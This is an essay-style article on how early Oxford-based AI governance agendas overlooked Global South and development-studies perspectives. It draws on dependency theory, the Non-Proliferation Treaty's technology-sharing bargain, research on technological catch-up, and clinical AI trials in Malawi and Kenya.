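# Development studies and Global South perspectives missing from early AI governance agendas

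## Diffusion, proliferation and the charge against early AI governance

AI governance is the study and design of the norms, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). It differs from AI safety, the technical work of making AI systems behave as their designers intend. The field covers subjects from facial recognition in city streets to treaties on autonomous weapons, and involves governments, companies, universities and campaign groups. One part of it, catastrophic-risk governance, deals with extreme harms such as war between great powers, loss of human control over AI or human extinction.

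From about 2014, a small group of researchers centred on Oxford wrote the first agendas for work on extreme harms from AI. Critics have since argued that these researchers overlooked the poorer countries where most people live, along with decades of scholarship on how these countries acquire technology and on what terms. Some critics add that the researchers saw the spread of AI to poorer countries much as diplomats see the spread of nuclear weapons.

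### An Oxford institute and its agenda

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford in 2005. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is the fullest history of FHI. Sandberg, an insider, called it an oral history and warned that it would be neither unbiased nor complete. He lists philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics among the disciplines that FHI drew on. AI became a main subject almost by accident. Bostrom began a book on threats to human survival in 2009, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about machines far more capable than people.

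FHI received several large grants after the book was published. In 2015 its researchers received $1.8 million from the first grant round of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that also ran influential conferences on AI. Open Philanthropy, an American foundation, then gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The donation behind the 2018 grant was then the largest in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty.

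By then the institute's members had concluded that a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough, because companies and governments would still have to apply it. The political scientist Allan Dafoe joined in 2017 to set up a Governance of AI Program. Sandberg writes that with this programme and its first research agenda, the field had "a name, a plan, and a home". The programme grew into FHI's largest team and left the university in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. FHI closed in April 2024, after the philosophy faculty declined to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

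A research agenda matters more in a young field than in an old one. New economics students learn which questions are important from textbooks, journals and supervisors. A year-old field has none of these, so its researchers have to rely on a document that lists the important questions and explains why they are important. Sandberg describes writing agendas as a step in "field-building" that comes after showing that progress on a topic is possible and before founding organisations. The eventual hope is to steer funding and interest. Dafoe (2018) had these uses in mind for *AI Governance*. He wanted to orient researchers, and he addressed scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who already prioritised extreme stakes.

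A doctoral student can work on a question missing from a research agenda, but must first persuade a supervisor and a funder that it belongs to the field. This is why critics study the early writings of one institute so closely, even though it had only about forty staff at its peak. It is hard to say how much the documents themselves steered the field, since the same few people wrote them, hired the researchers and advised the donors.

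### One model, two descriptions

Diffusion is a neutral term for the spread of a technology to new users, firms and countries. Proliferation can describe the same spread but implies that it is a danger to be limited, a usage that comes from nuclear arms control.

Suppose a hospital in Malawi downloads an open-weight model, an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run, and uses it to help nurses interpret symptoms. A health official would call this adoption and see an obvious need for it. Malawi has fewer than 40 paediatricians, or about one for every 50,000 child patients, according to allAfrica's *Malawi* (2026). Some of the country's hospitals already use IMPALA, a Dutch system that combines bedside monitors with machine learning and warns nurses up to three hours before a child's condition becomes critical. Two of these hospitals recorded 40 to 51 per cent fewer deaths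 in 2023/24 than in the year before they had it. This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the software from the effects of the new monitors or a year with less disease. *Can AI Augmented Fetal Monitoring Prevent Intrapartum Stillbirth and Neonatal Death* reports that stillbirths during labour and early newborn deaths also fell substantially at a hospital in Malawi, while caesarean deliveries rose a little.

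Both systems are useful for only one task. For a general language model, the best evidence comes from Kenya. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in 16 clinics, which assigned 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, to work with or without a model that commented on their notes. The model cost about four US cents per patient. Officers who had it wrote better notes and were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan, but their patients did not clearly fare better. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose officers had the model and 2.0 per cent of those whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of treatment failure were lower with the model, but the margin of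 error included no effect. The trial also showed how much depends on the people using the model. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had raised its most serious alert, and judged its advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92 per cent of them. The officers followed that advice in full in only a fifth of cases.

An official who thinks in terms of adoption sees wider diffusion as the goal, and will therefore ask about training, electricity, internet connections, tests on local patients and who pays. OpenAI and the Gates Foundation reason this way in OpenAI's *Horizon 1000*, which commits $50 million in money, technology and support to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics and the communities around them by 2028, starting in Rwanda.

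A security official sees a risk in the same server. A general model that can reason about a child's fever may also be able to help someone write malicious software or grow a pathogen. Once the parameters are on a machine outside the developer's control, the developer cannot see what users ask or take the model back, and a skilled user can train away its refusals. The hospital's own copy adds almost nothing to this danger, since anyone with an internet connection can download the same file. The official therefore focuses on the model's release, and the sensible policies seem to be keeping the parameters secret, licensing developers or restricting exports of the chips that run large models. The hospital may lose its model under such rules without anyone having considered the hospital.

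A developer can take a middle course by keeping the parameters and letting the hospital send questions over the internet, where the company can watch for misuse. The Kenyan tool worked inside a cloud-based record system. But remote access requires a dependable connection and subjects the hospital to a foreign company's prices and terms. IMPALA, by contrast, stores its data on a server in the hospital.

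Scholars of arms control noticed long before the AI debate that the choice of word matters. Mutimer (1994), in *Reimagining Security*, traced "proliferation" to biology, where it means the growth of cells by division and is used most often in research on cancer. Applied to weapons, he argued, the metaphor suggests that technology spreads outward from a source to recipients, which makes cutting off supply seem the natural remedy. It also suggests that technology spreads by itself, and he thought this hid people's motives for selling or wanting it, including economic development. He was writing after the 1991 Gulf War, as Western governments extended the word from nuclear weapons to chemical and biological arms, missiles and even conventional forces, and he observed that supplier controls expanded with it. Pelopidas (2011), in *The Oracles of Proliferation*, made a related complaint about American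 nuclear experts, arguing that their reliance on the metaphor had distorted the history of nuclear weapons and narrowed the policies they could imagine.

This criticism applies only partly to AI. Unlike a reactor, a model file can be copied very easily, and it cannot be recalled after release. Someone could favour controls on supply for those reasons alone, without relying on any metaphor. Mutimer's evidence is also a close reading of official statements, which cannot show that governments with a different vocabulary would have acted differently. The criticism does fit AI in another respect, because running a large model takes chips, power, skilled staff and a reason to run it. Someone who pictures only a technology spreading from a source will overlook all of that, including what the Kenyan trial set out to measure.

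Not everyone at FHI sided with the security official from the start. Sandberg presents openness in AI development as an unsettled question, since sharing might reduce risk by narrowing disparities and letting more people contribute, or it might spread dangerous capabilities. Bostrom had set out some of the main considerations in a 2017 paper.

### Which countries are the Global South?

The Global South is the usual name for the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania, many of them former colonies. Some writers use "Global Majority" instead. The term has little to do with the equator, since it includes India but excludes Australia.

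The common objection to the term "Global South" is that it lumps together countries with little in common. India has nuclear weapons and a large software industry. Brazil is a big industrial economy. Most people in Chad have no electricity at home. A limit on the export of advanced chips could cripple an Indian AI company but would go almost unnoticed in Chad. Png (2022), whose *At the Tensions of South and North* is one of the main statements of the critics' case, finds the term useful for building solidarity but accepts that it obscures differences of regime, wealth and interest. She notes that most low- and middle-income countries are still extending internet access and power grids, and also points to technology start-ups in Nairobi, Lagos, Cape Town and Addis Ababa. Some of the scholars she draws on drop geography and use "Global South" for excluded people anywhere, including those in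 rich countries. The country-based definition is the relevant one for a dispute about export rules, aid and treaties, because those instruments apply to countries.

China does not fit neatly into any definition of the Global South. It suffered invasion by Western powers and has a long-standing place in Third World politics, yet its technology companies compete with the largest American ones. Through its Digital Silk Road, it builds digital infrastructure in poorer countries, which some scholars call neocolonial and others call an alternative to Western domination. How one classifies China affects the verdict on the early agendas. FHI published a long report by Jeffrey Ding on China's AI capabilities in 2018, so a critic who counts China as part of the Global South cannot say that the institute ignored the South. But Western researchers studied China mainly as a rival to the United States,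 so their interest in it is little evidence of how they thought about poorer countries such as Malawi.

### Three versions of the charge

Critics name four bodies of research that the early agendas lacked. Economists and historians of technological catch-up study how poorer countries learn to use, adapt and then produce technology at the level of the leading countries. Dependency theorists hold that the terms on which poorer countries trade with and borrow from richer ones constrain their development. Research on the digital divide measures inequalities in access to digital technology, skill in using it and benefit from it. Studies of data work describe the people, many of them low-paid workers in the Global South, who label, check and filter the data companies use to train AI systems.

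Png raises matters from all four fields, including patents that obstruct technology transfer and annotation companies that withhold workers' pay. But her target is wider than the Oxford group, because the "dominant" discourse she describes includes Western governments, industry, standards bodies and military funders. Some of her evidence concerns this wider discourse. She cites a review by Anna Jobin and colleagues, which found Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia underrepresented in debates on AI ethics, and a count that places 58 per cent of the activity on AI policy frameworks in Europe and North America and 1.4 per cent in Africa. These figures show an imbalance in AI policy at large, but only the Oxford researchers' own texts can show what that small group wrote about catastrophic risk.

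The charge against those texts comes in three versions, and critics often run them together.

One version of the charge is that researchers left poorer countries out. This is the easiest version to check, but its seriousness is the hardest to judge, because every agenda leaves out most of the world, and an author concerned with extreme risks has a reason to begin with the countries that build the most advanced systems. The omission becomes a fault if the missing material bears on questions the author asked. For example, anyone who asks how to reach a worldwide agreement on AI needs to know how governments behave when others deny them a technology.

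(b) The researchers distrusted the spread of AI in general and regarded it as dangerous everywhere. Someone with this view could also object to a new laboratory in California, because they expect more developers to increase the pressure to cut corners and more users to increase misuse. The view implies no opinion of poorer countries, but policies based on it may still hurt them most, since a rich country can build its own models or bargain for access and the Malawian hospital can do neither. A critic can therefore object to the effects without accusing anyone of prejudice.

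(c) The charge of singling out is that researchers treated the spread of AI to poorer countries in particular as a danger. This is the most serious charge and needs the most specific evidence, namely a passage that treats the same model, in the same kind of hands, as more alarming because of the country it reaches. One test is to replace a poor country in the warning, such as Malawi, with a rich one, such as Norway. If the warning reads just as well, its author was worried about diffusion in general, not about poor countries in particular. Warnings about "unstable" or "irresponsible" states are harder to judge because they name no region but may apply mostly to poorer states.

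A text that never mentions poorer countries cannot also single them out as a threat. General distrust is compatible with either omitting them or singling them out.

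## Dependency theory and the nuclear bargain, 1950 to 1985

Economists and diplomats from poorer countries argued about who gains from new technology and who may withhold it long before the same questions arose about AI. After the Second World War, economists working on Latin America asked why progress in the industrial countries had done so little for the countries that supplied them with food and raw materials. Their answers became dependency theory. Diplomats fought over access to technology in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and in a proposed United Nations code on the sale of technology, which governments negotiated until 1985 but never adopted.

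### Who keeps the gains from productivity?

The usual advice to countries such as Brazil and Argentina had been to specialise in exporting coffee, wheat and copper, and to import machines and cloth. In theory, manufactured goods would get cheaper as British or American factories became more efficient, so a Brazilian coffee grower would benefit without Brazil having to build factories of its own.

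Raúl Prebisch, a former head of Argentina's central bank, attacked this advice in *The Economic Development of Latin America and its principal problems* (1950), an essay for the UN's Economic Commission for Latin America. He accepted that the reasoning was sound but denied its premise, that the benefits of technical progress spread to everyone through lower prices or higher incomes. He argued that they spread through the industrial "centre" but largely stopped there, so the "periphery", which sold the centre its food and raw materials, received much less.

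Prebisch's evidence was a series of British trade prices showing how many manufactured goods a fixed quantity of raw materials would buy. With 1876–80 set at 100, the figure was 85.8 just before the First World War, 67.3 in the early 1920s and 64.1 in 1936–38. He wrote that prices had turned "steadily" against raw materials, but about half of the fall in his table came between the eve of the war and the early 1920s. Economists have argued ever since about whether the figures show a single shock or a lasting trend, which would need different explanations.

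The direction of the change was surprising in any case, because productivity had probably grown faster in factories than on farms, which should have made manufactures cheaper relative to crops. Prebisch used a numerical example to show what must have happened instead, and a simplified version with his growth rates follows.

Suppose a farmer grows 100 sacks of coffee a year, a factory worker makes 100 lamps, and a sack and a lamp each cost $1. Better methods raise the farmer's output to 120 sacks and the worker's to 160 lamps. If both still earn $100, competition lowers prices as costs fall, and the price of lamps falls further than that of coffee. But if the farmer's income rises to $120, in line with output, while the worker's rises to $180, faster than output, lamps become more expensive.

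| | Price of a sack | Price of a lamp | Lamps the farmer's income buys | Sacks the worker's income buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $1.00 | $1.00 | 100 | 100 |
| Incomes stay the same, prices fall | $0.83 | $0.63 | 160 | 120 |
| Incomes rise to $120 and $180 | $1.00 | $1.13 | 107 | 180 |

Output is the same in the last two rows, but it is divided differently between the farmer and the worker. When prices fall, the farmer gets the full benefit of the improvement in lamp-making. When factory incomes rise instead, the farmer can buy only 7 per cent more lamps despite producing a fifth more coffee. Prebisch concluded that the centre had kept all the gains from its own progress and taken part of the periphery's as well.

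Prebisch explained why incomes behaved so differently by looking at booms and slumps. In a boom, the prices of raw materials rise faster than those of finished goods, and money flows to the periphery. Factory owners in the centre compete for workers and unions press for higher pay, so part of the profit goes to wages. When the slump comes, workers in the centre resist cuts. Manufacturers save on raw materials instead, and plantation workers, who seldom have unions, cannot stop their incomes from falling. Raw-material prices fall further relative to manufactures in the slump than they rose in the boom, so the gap widens from one cycle to the next. Prebisch did not think strong plantation unions would have solved the problem, because unsold goods would pile up in the centre, factories would cut production, and demand for raw materials would drop until incomes at the periphery fell.

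A second cause is that people spend a smaller share of their income on food as they grow richer. A family whose income doubles may buy a car, but it will not drink twice as much coffee. Economists call this Engel's law. The American economist Charles Kindleberger had used it in 1943 to predict that the terms of trade, the price of a country's exports relative to the price of its imports, would move against agricultural countries.

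The argument is known as the Prebisch-Singer thesis because Hans Singer, a German-born economist at UN headquarters in New York, published a similar one in the same month of 1950. Toye and Toye (2012), in *The Origins and Interpretation of the Prebisch-Singer Thesis*, used letters and drafts to show that Prebisch took the finding of a long-run decline from an anonymous UN study that Singer had written. Singer was more interested in whether trade was fair than in how it fluctuated. He wondered whether the colonial powers were giving up their colonies only because the world economy would now produce on its own the division of labour they had once enforced. His study concluded that poorer countries had helped to raise living standards in industrial countries without a corresponding return. The UN sub-commission that had prompted the study accepted its statistics, somewhat grudgingly, but rejected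 that conclusion.

The statistics have weaknesses too. Prebisch himself regretted that the price indexes did not account for quality. A lorry of 1938 was a better machine than one of 1913, so a higher price may have bought more. Other economists soon objected that British import prices included freight, which had become much cheaper, so a fall in the Liverpool price did not always mean a lower price in Santos. A 1998 study cited by Toye and Toye found that both harmful effects described by Prebisch and Singer had operated strongly in the forty years after the Second World War, with a net decline of about 1 per cent a year. Toye and Toye call this relatively small, but over forty years it would cut what a sack of coffee can buy by about a third.

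Prebisch was more moderate than his reputation suggests. He wanted Latin America to industrialise while continuing to trade, because exports paid for machinery. He warned against replacing imports regardless of cost, and against duplicating industries in neighbouring countries. Modern technique, he wrote, was available to those with "the capacity and perseverance to assimilate it". On this view, the ability to absorb technology was part of the problem, along with the terms of trade.

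He also argued that general economic theory had a "false sense of universality", a complaint that critics of early AI governance would echo. He did not expect economists in the great countries to put Latin America first, since they had serious problems of their own. The work belonged to Latin American economists, who would need to master foreign theories without submitting to them. On this view, scholars may reasonably write about the problems nearest home, but they are wrong to present the result as a theory of the whole world.

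### Frank against Cardoso and Faletto

By the 1960s several Latin American countries had built factories behind high tariffs, but many of their old difficulties remained. A younger group of writers concluded that Prebisch had not gone far enough, though they disagreed about what that implied.

Andre Gunder Frank, a Chicago-trained economist who had moved to Chile, took the most radical position. In *The Development of Underdevelopment*, Frank (1966) distinguished "undeveloped" countries, such as Britain before it had modern industry, from "underdeveloped" ones, such as Chile, whose condition he attributed to centuries of trade and investment on terms that suited others. He argued that rich "metropoles" drew wealth from poor "satellites", and that within each country the capital city drained the provinces in the same way. Brazil was his clearest case. The Northeast, Minas Gerais and the Amazonian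 North had each prospered by exporting to the world market, then sunk into poverty when demand or productivity fell.

Frank held that poorer countries could now develop only if they stayed clear of most "relations of diffusion" with rich ones. Most economists of the time expected capital, institutions and values to spread from rich countries to poor ones and bring development with them. Frank distrusted the spread of technology because he thought it harmed the recipient, whereas a security official distrusts it because of what the recipient might do with it.

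Frank pointed out that industry in São Paulo had grown most during the two world wars and the Great Depression, when Brazil's links to the centre were weak. He predicted that foreign capital would draw the city's industry back into dependence and limit its development. Brazil's economy then grew by about 10% a year between 1968 and 1973, with a great deal of foreign investment, before falling into a severe debt crisis in the 1980s. The boom is hard to reconcile with Frank's forecast. The debt crisis fits it better, but does not show that Brazil would have done better with weaker links to the centre.

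In *Dependency and development in Latin America* (1979), first published in Spanish in 1969, the Brazilian sociologist Fernando Henrique Cardoso, who later became his country's president, and the Chilean sociologist Enzo Faletto treated dependence and growth as compatible. In their view, Latin American countries had exchanged their old dependence on commodity buyers for dependence on multinational companies. These companies built factories and paid wages, but they kept their research in their home countries, sent profits abroad and made many goods that only the better-off could buy. A country could therefore industrialise and still have little say over what it produced or how.

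Domestic politics strongly influenced the outcome. Local landowners who controlled the main export, as Argentina's cattle and grain producers did, could invest the proceeds and bargain with foreigners. When a foreign company ran a mine as an enclave, the state got little beyond the tax it managed to collect. Frank gave these differences less weight because he thought the world system pushed all satellites in the same direction.

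The quarrel had practical consequences. If ties to rich countries cause underdevelopment, a government should cut them, which Frank's readers tended to think required a socialist revolution. But if the ties only limit development, a government can seek better terms. The Brazilian Marxist Ruy Mauro Marini called Cardoso a shield-bearer of the bourgeoisie for seeming to doubt that revolution was necessary. Cardoso and a co-author replied that Marini's position was ineffective and dangerous.

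### South Korea, Taiwan and the replies

South Korea was poorer than most of Latin America in 1960, but in 1996 it joined the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a club of mainly rich countries. Taiwan's economy grew in much the same way. Both sold large quantities of manufactured goods to the United States and Japan, and so grew rich through the kind of ties that Frank had urged poorer countries to escape. Many economists took this as conclusive evidence against his theory.

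The two successes refute Frank's claim in its general form. Whether they refute dependency theory as a whole depends on what the theory is, and Kvangraven (2020) argues in *Beyond the Stereotype* that critics chose the easiest version to attack. She prefers to see dependency theory as a research programme, the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos's term for work in which researchers share a core hypothesis and a method, and test and replace more specific theories around that core. The core hypothesis is that capitalist development tends to widen gaps between countries. Kvangraven adds three habits of inquiry: studying development as part of world history, looking closely at what each economy produces and how, and asking what particular constraints weak economies face. The hypothesis implies that catching up is difficult and unlikely but not impossible, so two successes cannot refute it.

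Her account of South Korea begins under Japanese rule, well before the export boom. Japan wanted to integrate the two economies and, after mass protests in 1919, gave Korean businessmen a place in its industrial plans, whereas many colonial powers saw local industry only as something to exploit. After independence the government protected domestic industries while promoting exports. It bought foreign licences and kept ownership in national hands. All this required imported machinery and technology, so South Korea ran large trade deficits for years. Most countries that try this run out of foreign currency. South Korea avoided this because it was a front-line Cold War ally and foreign finance was plentiful. Taiwan, another former Japanese colony under American protection, had similar advantages.

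The explanation is persuasive about South Korea, but it exposes the programme to the old complaint that it is hard to imagine any evidence against the theory. Countries that stay poor confirm it, and those that grow rich are treated as having had special help. In 1975 the economist Sanjaya Lall had argued that a useful concept of dependence must identify features that rich countries lack, and that someone must then show that those features do harm. Reliance on exports fails the first test, since many rich countries rely on exports too. Kvangraven concedes that some dependency writers, including Frank, used circular arguments, but replies that the better ones traced particular causes.

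Her second case, Indonesia, allows a rough check. Indonesia was also strategically valuable in the Cold War. It received a great deal of Western aid, was the leading recipient of Japanese aid and loans, and had oil money. Manufacturing grew from about 9 per cent of the economy in 1960 to 24 per cent in 2012, and the country moved from selling logs to selling plywood. But the surge in manufactured exports after 1980 came largely from Japanese companies that used Indonesia as an export base and brought their own technology, and Indonesia still buys its most advanced technology abroad. Foreign money and a powerful patron were evidently not enough. Ownership, local skills and the state's choices also mattered, which is closer to Cardoso and Faletto's position than to any law of world capitalism.

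Kvangraven (2023) writes in *Dependency theory* that the theory almost disappeared from university courses during the 1970s and 1980s and has revived only in recent decades. Hesketh (2025), in *Towards a New Dialectics of Dependency Theory*, still calls it arguably the most important theoretical tradition to come out of Latin America. A philosopher or political scientist who trained in the 2000s and began to write about AI in 2014 could easily never have encountered it. Its absence from the early agendas would then reflect what universities taught more than a decision to exclude it.

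### A new economic order and a code that failed

Governments took up these ideas while academics were still disputing them. Prebisch went on to head the UN Conference on Trade and Development (Love, 1980, *Raul Prebisch and the Origins of the Doctrine of Unequal Exchange*). At its first meeting, in 1964, the developing countries formed a bloc called the Group of 77. They had enough votes to pass almost any resolution in the UN General Assembly, but little power to make rich countries comply.

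Developing countries' confidence peaked after oil exporters roughly quadrupled the price of oil in 1973–74 and showed that sellers of a raw material could sometimes dictate terms. On 1 May 1974 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration calling for a New International Economic Order. Developing countries wanted control over their natural resources and over foreign companies on their soil, easier access to rich countries' markets, and more aid. They also wanted an agreement linking the prices of their exports to those of the manufactures they imported, which would have reversed the decline in relative export prices that Singer and Prebisch had described. The oil price rise inspired the plan but was a weak basis for it, because few other commodities could be controlled as oil was and the poorest oil importers suffered most from the higher price.

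The demands also covered technology. A firm in Peru that wanted a modern process for making dyes usually had to license it from a foreign company. The contract might require the firm to buy its chemicals from that company at whatever price the company set, forbid it to export the dye, and make it hand over any improvement its engineers made. Each clause could leave the firm with a working factory but little chance of becoming a competitor. In 1970 Peru and its partners in the Andean Pact, a regional trade bloc, had agreed to reject contracts with many such clauses. But a small country that refuses a contract may lose the technology, so the Group of 77 wanted one set of rules for everybody.

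Formal negotiations on an International Code of Conduct on the Transfer of Technology opened in 1978. The parties agreed on much of the text, but not on the provisions that would have changed contracts. The Group of 77 wanted a binding treaty that prohibited restrictive clauses on the grounds that they held back development. Western governments wanted voluntary guidelines that condemned a clause only if it unreasonably restrained competition, the test in their own antitrust laws. They also wanted more lenient treatment for dealings between a parent company and its subsidiary, through which much technology moved. The two sides also could not agree on whose law would govern a contract or who would settle disputes.

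The governments drafting the code disagreed about what technology is. The Group of 77 tended to speak of it as a common heritage to which everyone should have access. Western governments mostly regarded it as the private property of companies. In their view, they could not order companies to share it, and companies might invest less in research if they had to. The concern about research is serious, and Prebisch had acknowledged something like it in 1950, when he asked whether technical progress would have been so rapid had the centre given away its fruits. A code could still have banned the worst clauses without forcing any company to sell its technology.

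The sixth session of the conference ended in June 1985 without agreement. By then a debt crisis had left many developing countries dependent on Western lenders, and several were competing for the foreign investment they had once hoped to regulate. Rich countries took the subject to trade negotiations, where they had more bargaining power. Those negotiations produced a binding agreement in 1994 that strengthened protection for patents and other intellectual property worldwide.

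### The right to peaceful nuclear technology

Poorer countries did obtain a written right to technology in nuclear diplomacy. In 1953 President Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace, a programme to share civilian nuclear technology, and newly independent governments believed his offer. Delegates from Asia and Africa who met at Bandung in Indonesia in 1955 welcomed nuclear energy and called for an international agency to promote it. Their final statement did not mention non-proliferation. *Accommodating Nutopia* (Futter and Samuel, 2023) traces a lasting outlook among the Non-Aligned Movement, the states that refused to join either Cold War bloc, back to Bandung. The scholar Columba Peoples coined the term "Nutopia" for the combination of fear of the bomb and great hope for nuclear power.

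The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 reflects that combination. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections. The nuclear powers that joined agreed not to pass weapons on and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. It also commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information, with consideration for "the needs of the developing areas of the world". Futter and Samuel credit the article to proposals by Nigeria, Mexico and Italy. The two superpowers accepted it partly because China had tested a bomb in 1964 and they wanted an agreement before others followed. Applying the word "proliferation" to AI without including Article IV leaves out the treaty's commitment to share peaceful technology.

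The article can be read in two ways. It may mean that nobody is entitled to forbid a peaceful programme, though a supplier can still decline to sell. Or it may mean that states with the technology owe some help to states without it. The wording supports both readings, since it contains a right and a promise of exchange. Much of the later dispute grew out of this ambiguity and the fact that the centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can enrich it further for a bomb.

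On 18 May 1974, less than three weeks after the UN declaration on a new economic order, India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. Exporting countries responded with a "trigger list" of items that they would sell only under international inspection, and then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which set voluntary guidelines for sensitive exports. India had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the tighter rules also affected states that had, and the exporters wrote them without the participation of most of the countries affected.

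The Non-Aligned Movement complained in 1979 that developed countries attached conditions to nuclear sales that were "incompatible with the national sovereignty of developing countries". Indonesia made essentially the same protest on the movement's behalf at the UN in 2016. Futter and Samuel explain that these governments believed they had given up the bomb and accepted inspection in exchange for technology, and that the suppliers had then changed the terms. Many governments came to describe non-proliferation measures as technology denial that limited their economic development.

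The suppliers had reasons for restricting exports. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grant-making organisation Longview Philanthropy, recalls in Asterisk that inspectors in the 1990s found secret plutonium work in Romania and North Korea and a covert weapons programme in Iraq, all parties to the treaty. He also notes that few countries built the bomb after 1974, when the CIA had named ten likely candidates. In his account, export controls helped by raising the cost of a bomb and slowing countries down. But military alliances also made the bomb less necessary, sanctions and the threat of force made it more dangerous to seek, and most governments came to feel that they did not want it. He thinks a careful cheater could still succeed. If restraint depends this much on what governments want, a system that many of them consider unfair carries a risk that suppliers cannot detect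 by tracking exports.

It is harder to say how much the controls held back development. Reactors are expensive, and a large one would have overwhelmed the power grid of many African countries. Futter and Samuel rely mainly on official statements, which are better evidence of a grievance than of how many power stations the controls prevented.

The grievance visibly affected the 2017 negotiations on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Many disarmament campaigners also opposed nuclear power, and the International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War asked that the treaty not encourage nuclear power in any way. Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Cuba and the Philippines each asked for language to protect peaceful uses. South Africa added that the treaty should impose no duties beyond those in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. The first draft did not protect peaceful uses, but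 the final preamble repeats the inalienable right almost word for word from Article IV of the 1968 treaty.

Governments disagreed more sharply over inspection. Sweden, Switzerland and the Netherlands wanted the new treaty to require the Additional Protocol, a stricter inspection agreement that the International Atomic Energy Agency had introduced in 1997 after the failures in Iraq and North Korea. Brazil, Egypt and several others rejected the protocol on principle as long as the nuclear powers neglected their side of the bargain, and the treaty kept the existing standard. Western critics called this a defect, but Futter and Samuel regard it as a deliberate choice by governments that did not want another restriction.

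They go further and argue that the ban would have been impossible without these concessions, because it needed fifty ratifications and most of its supporters came from the Global South. They have a good case, since several states openly refused the stricter rule. The preamble is weaker evidence, because no government opposed the added paragraph and nothing else in the treaty restricted nuclear energy. Any state that disliked the paragraph gave up little by accepting it, and nobody had to choose between the paragraph and the ban. The Non-Aligned Movement publicly resists making the Additional Protocol compulsory, yet most of its members have signed it.

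## Research on technological catch-up and digital divides, 1986 to 2016

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised a right to peaceful nuclear technology, but countries also needed engineers, power lines and paying customers to make use of a reactor. Economists who study technological catch-up wanted to know why the same machine could transform one economy and make little difference to another. They concentrated on what the receiving country needs to have in place, and paid less attention than dependency theorists to the terms on which rich and poor countries trade.

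### The advantage of being behind

Alexander Gerschenkron, a Russian-born economic historian at Harvard, was optimistic about late industrialisation in his 1952 essay *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*. He expected latecomers to grow in sudden spurts because they could copy existing technology. German steelmakers, for example, could build the newest and largest furnaces while British owners were still running old ones. He also noticed that latecomers found substitutes for advantages Britain had, such as private fortunes to invest. Big banks financed heavy industry in Germany, while in Russia, where few people trusted banks with their savings, the state raised the money through taxes.

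In *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*, Abramovitz (1986) explained the advantage of being behind by the age of a country's machinery. Suppose two factories each replace a machine bought twenty years ago with the best one now available. The factory in the leading country had bought the best machine of its time, so it gains twenty years of technical progress. The factory in the poorer country had bought a design that was already twenty years out of date, so it gains forty. The further behind a country is, the more it gains each time it replaces equipment, and the gains shrink as it catches up.

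He checked this against estimates of output per hour worked in 16 industrialised countries from 1870 to 1979. The ranking by productivity in 1870 was almost the exact reverse of the ranking by growth over the following century, with a correlation of −0.97, where −1 would be a perfect reversal. But between 1938 and 1950, when war wrecked much of Europe and Japan, the countries that started ahead tended to grow faster.

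The result is less impressive than it looks, because all 16 countries were rich by 1979. A country that began poor and stayed poor could not have been in the sample. The economist J. Bradford De Long made this point in 1988 about a similar calculation by William Baumol. When De Long added countries that had looked promising in 1870, such as Argentina, Chile and Portugal, most of the convergence disappeared.

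Abramovitz argued that the countries with the best prospects for catching up were "technologically backward but socially advanced". A country usually falls behind for a reason, and the same weakness may stop it from using the technology it borrows. Catching up therefore also required what he called "social capability", a term he took from Kazushi Ohkawa and Henry Rosovsky's work on Japan. It included schooling, experience of running large organisations, financial markets that could raise money for them, and a willingness to let new firms challenge old ones.

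Abramovitz conceded of social capability that "no one knows just what it means or how to measure it". An economist can always decide afterwards that the countries that grew had it and the others lacked it, the same circularity critics found in some dependency theory. Abramovitz also thought that capability could grow with use, as people who work with a new technology change their schools and firms to suit it. If so, a country can start using a technology before it is ready, though the first years will probably go badly.

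### Learning inside the firm

*Absorptive Capacity* (1990), by Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, defined its subject as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. This ability depends mostly on what people in the firm already know. A company that employs chemists can read a rival's patent and see how to use it, while a company without them may not realise that the patent matters. Later writers extended the term to whole countries.

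Research therefore both produces inventions and keeps a firm able to learn from other people's. Cohen and Levinthal found support for this in data on American manufacturers, which tended to do more research where useful outside knowledge was harder to apply. They warned that a firm that neglects a field early on may never be able to enter it. The economists Howitt and Mayer began their theory of why countries divide into groups with that warning and Abramovitz's condition. In their model, countries that can only implement foreign technology end up growing as fast as countries that invent, but at a lower level of income, while those that cannot implement it fall further and further behind.

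Linsu Kim, a South Korean management scholar who applied Cohen and Levinthal's idea to his own country, described how Hyundai Motor learned to design engines. In the 1980s the company asked Mitsubishi, its partner and shareholder, for a modern engine design. Mitsubishi refused, so Hyundai's engineers decided to develop one themselves. The first prototype broke at its first test, and eleven more broke before one survived. Hyundai went through 324 test engines in all. It could keep going because it had spent years assembling and then redesigning other companies' cars, and because its sales paid for the failures.

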